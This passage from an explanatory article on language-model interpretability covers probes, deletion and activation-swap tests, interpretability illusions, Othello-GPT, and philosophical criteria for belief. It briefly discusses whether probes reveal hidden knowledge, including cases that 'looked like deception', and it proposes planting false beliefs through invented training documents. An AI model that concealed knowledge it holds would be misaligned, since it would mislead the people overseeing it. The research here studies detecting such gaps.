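Deletion can also remove too little. In an LSTM (an older kind of network) trained on parity, a new probe still scored 0.86 after 100 deletions (chance is 0.5), yet the model lost over 96% of its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's own argument, this shows that the model depended on some of the deleted directions, but it doesn't show that the model depended on the property. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 deletions.

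### When a swap opens an unused pathway

Swaps can mislead in the opposite way, by producing the expected effect through a route that the model does not normally use. The risk arises when a researcher swaps only one direction of an activation instead of all of it. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

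output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through the third number. The first number varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

An input of 2 gives the hidden numbers (2, 0, 2). Suppose a researcher swaps in the value from an input of 6 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two inputs differ by 4 in the first hidden number and by 0 in the second. The average difference is 2, so the swap adds 2 to both numbers and gives (4, 2, 2). The output becomes 0 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6, just as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But the swap used the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which does.

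Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people with the name that appears only once. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone some milk, the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8, a part of the layer that processes each token separately, contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP for a direction along which swapping the activation would make the model prefer the wrong name. Swapping along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas swapping the entire activation slightly increased it.

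The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where other evidence suggested that the model keeps this information, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A value above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

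Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the observed cases are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-number network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries x. In a real model, though, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, and the MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. Whether or not this direction is called an illusion, it is poor evidence about what the MLP normally contributes.

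An edit's effect can be compared with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which leaves the dormant part unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison to assess edits found by optimisation. An edit that has more effect than the whole swap is suspect, but it may still be genuine. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had more effect than the whole swap, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Checking that the edit is small would not help, because an edit along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations.

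### Controls for interventions

The comparison with random edits works only if they match the probe's edit in the ways that could affect accuracy. Besides matching the number of deleted directions, Jiang tried random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting one of these removed at most 0.4% of the model's above-chance accuracy, so the amount of variation removed does not fully explain the larger losses from deleting a probe's direction. In a pretrained model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction barely changed the activations, so the loss of only 0.02% doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

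An edit can easily lower a model's accuracy by accident, so an edit that produces a specific new behaviour is better evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, and the models almost never produced the target rhyme. The swap they were testing produced it in up to 96% of completions for one pair. They reported this control for the last word but not for the newline.

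Hanna and Ameisen compared the effects of suppressing and amplifying a model's internal features. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. They found features that represented "accountant" and similar words. When they set these features to zero, models chose "an" less often, and when they multiplied them by five, models that had wrongly chosen "a" became much more likely to choose "an". Setting random features to zero sometimes did harm too, but multiplying random features did not help.

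Another control restores the property after deletion. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT's prediction layer the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the layer. With detailed parts of speech, accuracy at predicting words recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the deletion had probably not destroyed much else. With grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests the deletion had removed other useful information too.

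### The board in Othello-GPT

Decoding and intervention agree unusually well in Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on lists of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) had already linked the board to the model's moves by using a nonlinear probe to edit activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler edit using the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", on which a linear probe far exceeds the text floor. They added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at every layer to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own.

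Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors because it was still predicting moves for the original board. With the edit, it averaged 0.10, or about one wrong move in every 20 positions. When they instead erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

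These results are hard to explain as damage or as an accident of optimisation. Random damage would not produce the legal moves for a different board, and the directions came from a probe trained to read the board, not from a search for edits that change the moves. According to Makelov and colleagues, editing the residual stream also reduces the risk that the edit works through a dormant pathway.

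From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules, since most empty squares are legal late in the game. But their edits still worked on late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board along with these rules.

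In the same game, a probe can also read the board from a model that doesn't use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger models. Editing the board in those activations did not change the model's moves to match, but the same edits worked in a four-layer model. The one-layer model probably doesn't use the board because it has no later layers to work out legal moves from it.

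### What a null result leaves open

If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the property through another copy. Makelov and colleagues also cite research showing that some normally inactive components compensate when a researcher disables another component. Similarly, testing the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT could have needed phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retained them at the end. They deleted this information at the last layer, which could not affect what earlier layers had already computed.

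Ma and Rui's null results at the newline are also limited because the original rhyming word was still in the prompt. If a model uses both tokens but relies more on the last word, a conflicting newline would not change its output. Swapping the newline while preventing later tokens from attending to the last word could test this. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% intervals for the newline's best layer also reached as high as 21% in some models, so a modest effect remains possible.

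Some information may matter only for continuations the model does not write. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models retain information about correct continuations they do not use. Deleting information about one continuation might have no effect when the model writes another, but could have caused errors if the model had started writing the first.

A null result is more convincing if tests show that the deletion worked and several different edits give the same result. For example, replacing a visual model's latents with zeros, noise or another question's latents changed its answers little. One of Jiang's runs comes close to showing that the deletion worked. After 23 deletions in a network trained on parity, a new linear probe scored 0.514, almost exactly chance, and the network still solved the task as well as before. The layer could still have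 stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read.

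## What more it takes to say that a model knows

Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms, switching the heating off. The strip carries information about the temperature and affects what the thermostat does, but few people would say the thermostat knows how warm the room is. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it, having good grounds for it and being right. So a property can be decodable from a model's activations and affect its output without the model having anything like a belief about it.

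### Harding's criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria, each with a test, for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

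A probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to show that an activation carries information about a property. To show that the model uses that information, a researcher edits the activation so that it carries less information about the property and the same information about everything else. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit has to make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, since the model may use a copy of the information that any one probe misses. It should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

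If a model uses a property, removing the information about it should cause errors related to that property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

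The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake the model makes. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could edit the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then became more confident that the sentence was grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

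Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and applies them only to parts of a model. Meeting all three would still not show that the model as a whole believes anything.

### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make an internal representation belief-like. Researchers can study a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. This test is a poor fit for a language model, which cannot collect the dollar and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

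Tracking the truth might help a language model predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point in reply to critics who argue that a model can't really know anything because all it does is predict text. They say this argument confuses a system's goal with its method.

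They propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of these to varying degrees. The table shows how these and Harding's criteria apply to a probe for whether a city is in a given country.

| Criterion | Proposed by | What the city probe would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Both | It separates true from false statements about cities that were not in its training data |
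| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | A high score for "Osaka is in Japan" goes with a low score for "Osaka is not in Japan" and a high score for "Japan contains Osaka" |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | The same direction works for other subjects, such as arithmetic or translation |
| Use | Both | Editing the activation along the direction changes what the model writes about Osaka in a way that makes sense |
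| Possible misrepresentation | Harding | When the model has the wrong country for a city, the direction has the wrong value too, and correcting it corrects the answer |

Marks and Tegmark's truth probes are accurate, and their edits, which change the model's true-or-false answers, are some evidence that the model uses the representation the probes find. But Herrmann and Levinstein also want evidence that the representation plays the role of a belief. They imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an edit pushed "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella.

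Suppose a traveller going to Osaka asks the model which currency to bring. If pushing "Osaka is in Japan" towards false along the probe's direction made the model stop recommending yen, the direction would function partly as a belief does. If the edit changed only the model's answers to true-or-false questions, the direction might just control the choice between the words "true" and "false".

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction of truth can differ between plain and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets that ranged from city locations to film reviews. It measured each probe's "recovered accuracy", its accuracy on a new dataset divided by that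 of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

These figures are hard to interpret without the accuracies they came from. If the best probe for a set of yes-or-no questions were right 62% of the time, guessing would recover 81% of that accuracy (0.50 / 0.62). When readers raised this problem, the post's author replied that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible but were not in the post.

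### Why a belief has to be able to be wrong

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements like "Osaka is in Japan", labelled true, and "Osaka is not in Japan", labelled false. A direction that detects the word "not" would classify every statement correctly, and the model might well use that direction. But it would also give a low score to "Osaka is not in China", which is true. It would be odd to call this a false belief about Osaka, because the activation correctly reflects the presence of "not". The researcher has mistaken a direction that tracks wording for one that tracks truth.

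Suppose a model falsely believes that Nicosia is in Greece instead of Cyprus. If a direction represents what the model holds true, "Nicosia is in Greece" should score high on it however the sentence is phrased. Lowering that score should also correct other answers that depend on the mistake, such as which country's embassy to contact about a visa. An edit that only changed whether the model registers the word "not" would not correct those answers.

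Information alone can't account for this kind of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske takes carrying information to be factive, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Looser definitions, such as statistical correlation, allow exceptions but don't determine whether an exception is an error or a sign that the state stands for something else. Harding settles this by looking at how the rest of the model uses the activation. If the later layers process the input as though it had a property it lacks, and the model does worse as a result, the activation has misrepresented the input.

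*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects a separate criterion for misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. Herrmann and Levinstein call the criterion redundant for truth, because anything that can mark a statement as true can also mark a false one as true. They may be right about the definition, but the test is still useful in practice because it distinguishes a direction for truth from one for wording.

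Accuracy can also be a misleading score for a probe meant to read a model's beliefs. If the model believes that Nicosia is in Greece, a probe that correctly read this belief would lose marks, because the statement "Nicosia is in Greece" is labelled "false". A probe that gave the right country would score higher, even though it described the model's belief less well.

### What people would call true

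People supply the labels used to train truth probes. *How well do truth probes generalise?* points out that this encourages a probe to predict what people would label correct, which may differ from what the model holds true. More data of the same kind would not help much, because researchers need settled, uncontroversial facts to label a dataset reliably. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, for such facts "true" nearly always coincides with "widely believed" and "easy to verify online".

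One early attempt to avoid labels was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on the idea that beliefs should be consistent. The experimenter adds "Yes" and then "No" to each question and trains a probe to give the two versions scores between 0 and 1 that minimise:

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min[p(Yes), p(No)]²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that gives every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0 therefore has zero loss. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can also give zero loss.

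For example, suppose a probe gives "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 if the city is in Europe, and the reverse if it is not. For "Is Paris in France?" the scores are 1 and 0, and for "Is Osaka in Japan?" they are 0 and 1. The loss is zero for both questions, although the probe is wrong about Osaka. A linear probe can find this solution only if the activations contain the right combination of features, so the proof alone does not show how often the method fails. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which unsupervised probes detected some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods to have similar trouble, for instance in separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

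Probes trained with labels also had problems. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The original statements contained no negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a failure of coherence, since a belief that Paris is the capital of France should come with disbelief in its negation.

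Later probes worked better on negated statements. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a contributor to Marks and Tegmark's work noted that truth and text probability correlate at −0.89 among negated Spanish–English translations, yet truth probes often work on them. The post found that 94.6% of the probes that recovered over 80% detected more than a statement's likelihood, judging by a test set of common misconceptions. Its author agreed that negated statements can separate truth from likely wording but doubted that they can separate truth from what people believe.

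In a more recent study, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measure coherence in 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. If a probe gives a statement a score of p and its opposite a score of q, their contradiction index is, in simplified form:

index = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a probe scores "Osaka is in Japan" at 0.85 and "Osaka is not in Japan" at 0.88, the index is 0.77, a clear contradiction. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of 0.20. Sadiekh and colleagues report that probes separate statements more accurately in larger models, and that the probes' scores are more stable in models trained to follow instructions.

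This is only indirect evidence about belief, because the study contrasts harmful statements with safe ones, and a probe could separate "Women are too emotional to lead" from "Women are effective leaders in many fields" by their tone. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", and scores got worse for models whose representations had seemed well aligned. So an arbitrary marker is not enough to produce the good scores, but a probe that mainly detects the word "not" would also do worse after this change.

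A better test would change what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that researchers control a model's evidence and could in principle trick it into having terrible beliefs. For example, researchers could train a model on invented documents that put Osaka in Korea, until it gave travel advice that assumed this. A probe that tracks the model's beliefs should then give "Osaka is in Korea" a high score, while one that tracks what people would call true should not.

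### Knowledge that the output lacks

A probe is most useful if it can reveal something that the model's answers do not. *Inside-Out* (2025) presents evidence of such hidden knowledge. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge of the question, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. A stricter measure, K\*, counts a question as fully known only if the correct answer scores higher in every pair.

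External scores come from the probabilities in the model's output, and internal scores come from a probe on its activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal K exceeds external K. *Inside-Out* tested three models on four types of fact. In all 12 combinations, internal K was higher than K from any external score, and the differences were statistically significant. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

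Llama's gap was small largely because of one external method, in which the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "True". This method did better than the other external methods in every combination. Some knowledge therefore seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer but appears when it only has to check one. Because this gap depends on how the researcher asks, it need not mean that the model is concealing anything.

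Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had looked for other reasons why a probe might do better than a model's answers. They trained linear probes to recognise correct answers in two models that are now old and small, and obtained these accuracies (in percent):

| Questions | GPT-2 XL, answers | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
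| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Disagreement with a probe doesn't by itself show that GPT-J knows many of its answers about CREAK claims are wrong. Liu and colleagues checked how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed. Only CREAK had many cases that looked like deception, with the model confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. More often, one of the two had low confidence.

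They attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 after true claims and 0.7 after false ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the model calls every claim true and is right half the time. Moving the threshold to 0.8 makes it right every time. The information was already in the output probabilities, so a probe that classified every claim correctly would not have found hidden information.

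The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on question-and-answer pairs, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. The probes missed some of the information in the models' answers, since a weighted average of the two scored higher than the probe alone in four of the six cases, reaching 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ.

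The calibration explanation applies less well to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how each question's answers rank against one another, so making every probability less extreme would not change it. Labelled training may still explain part of the gap, since it can teach a probe which features go with correct answers. But that training cannot teach a probe the answers to new questions, so if the wording doesn't reveal them, the information must come from the model. *Inside-Out* is therefore good evidence that models hold factual information that their usual answers do not reflect. Whether this amounts to belief depends on criteria its ranking test doesn't measure, especially whether the model uses the information.

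### "Knows" as shorthand for "decodable"

One could avoid these difficulties by using a weaker definition of "knows". Oliver's Notes uses the word for information that is decodable but missing from the output. This makes the claim easy to check and makes clear that a benchmark of answers and a probe can both be accurate about the same model.

The same page lists reasons information might not reach the output. A later attention head might suppress a word, later layers might fail to pass the information on, the model might spread its probability over several phrasings of the same answer, or training might have taught it to refuse. An intervention can distinguish these cases. For example, if a head is suppressing the word, disabling that head should make the word more probable.

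Taken literally, the shorthand counts only facts that the output does not express, so a model that correctly answers "Paris" does not know the capital of France. Dropping that condition makes the shorthand too broad, because a model then knows anything that a sufficiently powerful probe can extract from its activations, including by-products that the model never uses.

The shorthand also leaves no good way to describe a false belief. If a model wrongly places Nicosia in Greece but a probe trained on correct labels decodes "Cyprus", the model counts as knowing that Nicosia is in Cyprus, even if every travel plan it writes puts the city in Greece. People usually want to know what a model believes so that they can predict what it will do, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein require use and uniformity. Anyone who means only that a probe can read something could write "decodable" instead of "knows".

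### A claim about the choice not taken

People sometimes make stronger claims, such as that a model considered an alternative before choosing. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three meanings such a claim might have: the activations contain information about a possible future, the model constructs that future as it works on the problem, or the information influences its choice.

Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it the rules of small mazes in which first moves A and B lead down separate branches. Sion then used a probe on the activation just before the model's answer to pick, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model did not choose. A pair of related mazes counted as a success only if the probe was right in both. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the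 model's choice.

The probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen move, so this failure was not evidence that the model lacked the information. A better probe, which used the model's activations at the point where the model had read each candidate's label, succeeded in about 69% of pairs. But only two states were at the right depth, one on each branch, so the other state could be identified by elimination once the chosen one was known. A decoder that used elimination succeeded in 82%.

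Sion then built pairs of mazes in which the branch not taken splits in two. One path leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second maze swaps them. Each candidate's activations were identical across the two mazes, because the model had read the candidates' labels before reaching the lines that differed. A decoder that used only these activations and the model's choice would give the same answer both times, so it could be right at most half the time.

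When the new probe was also given the activation just before the answer, it was right 52.1% of the time, with an interval of 48.0% to 55.7%. It was right 75.6% of the time about where the chosen branch led, so it could detect information of a similar kind. These tests were exploratory and used only one model, and they don't rule out a small effect. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the lines that differed came before the candidates' labels, but then the candidates' activations could have contained part of the answer.

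Sion requires a clearly defined target, a measurement before the answer, and a signal that changes when the rejected option changes before claiming that activations contain information about that option. The score also has to beat baselines built from the prompt, the choice and the candidates, and other tests have to show that the probe can detect this kind of information. To argue that the model works out the future as it decides, a researcher would have to vary how much searching the problem requires and look for matching changes inside the model. To argue that the future influences the choice, the researcher would have to edit the model's representation of that future and predict how the choice would change. Sion ran neither of these last two tests, so it is still unknown whether Gemma considers the branch it rejects.
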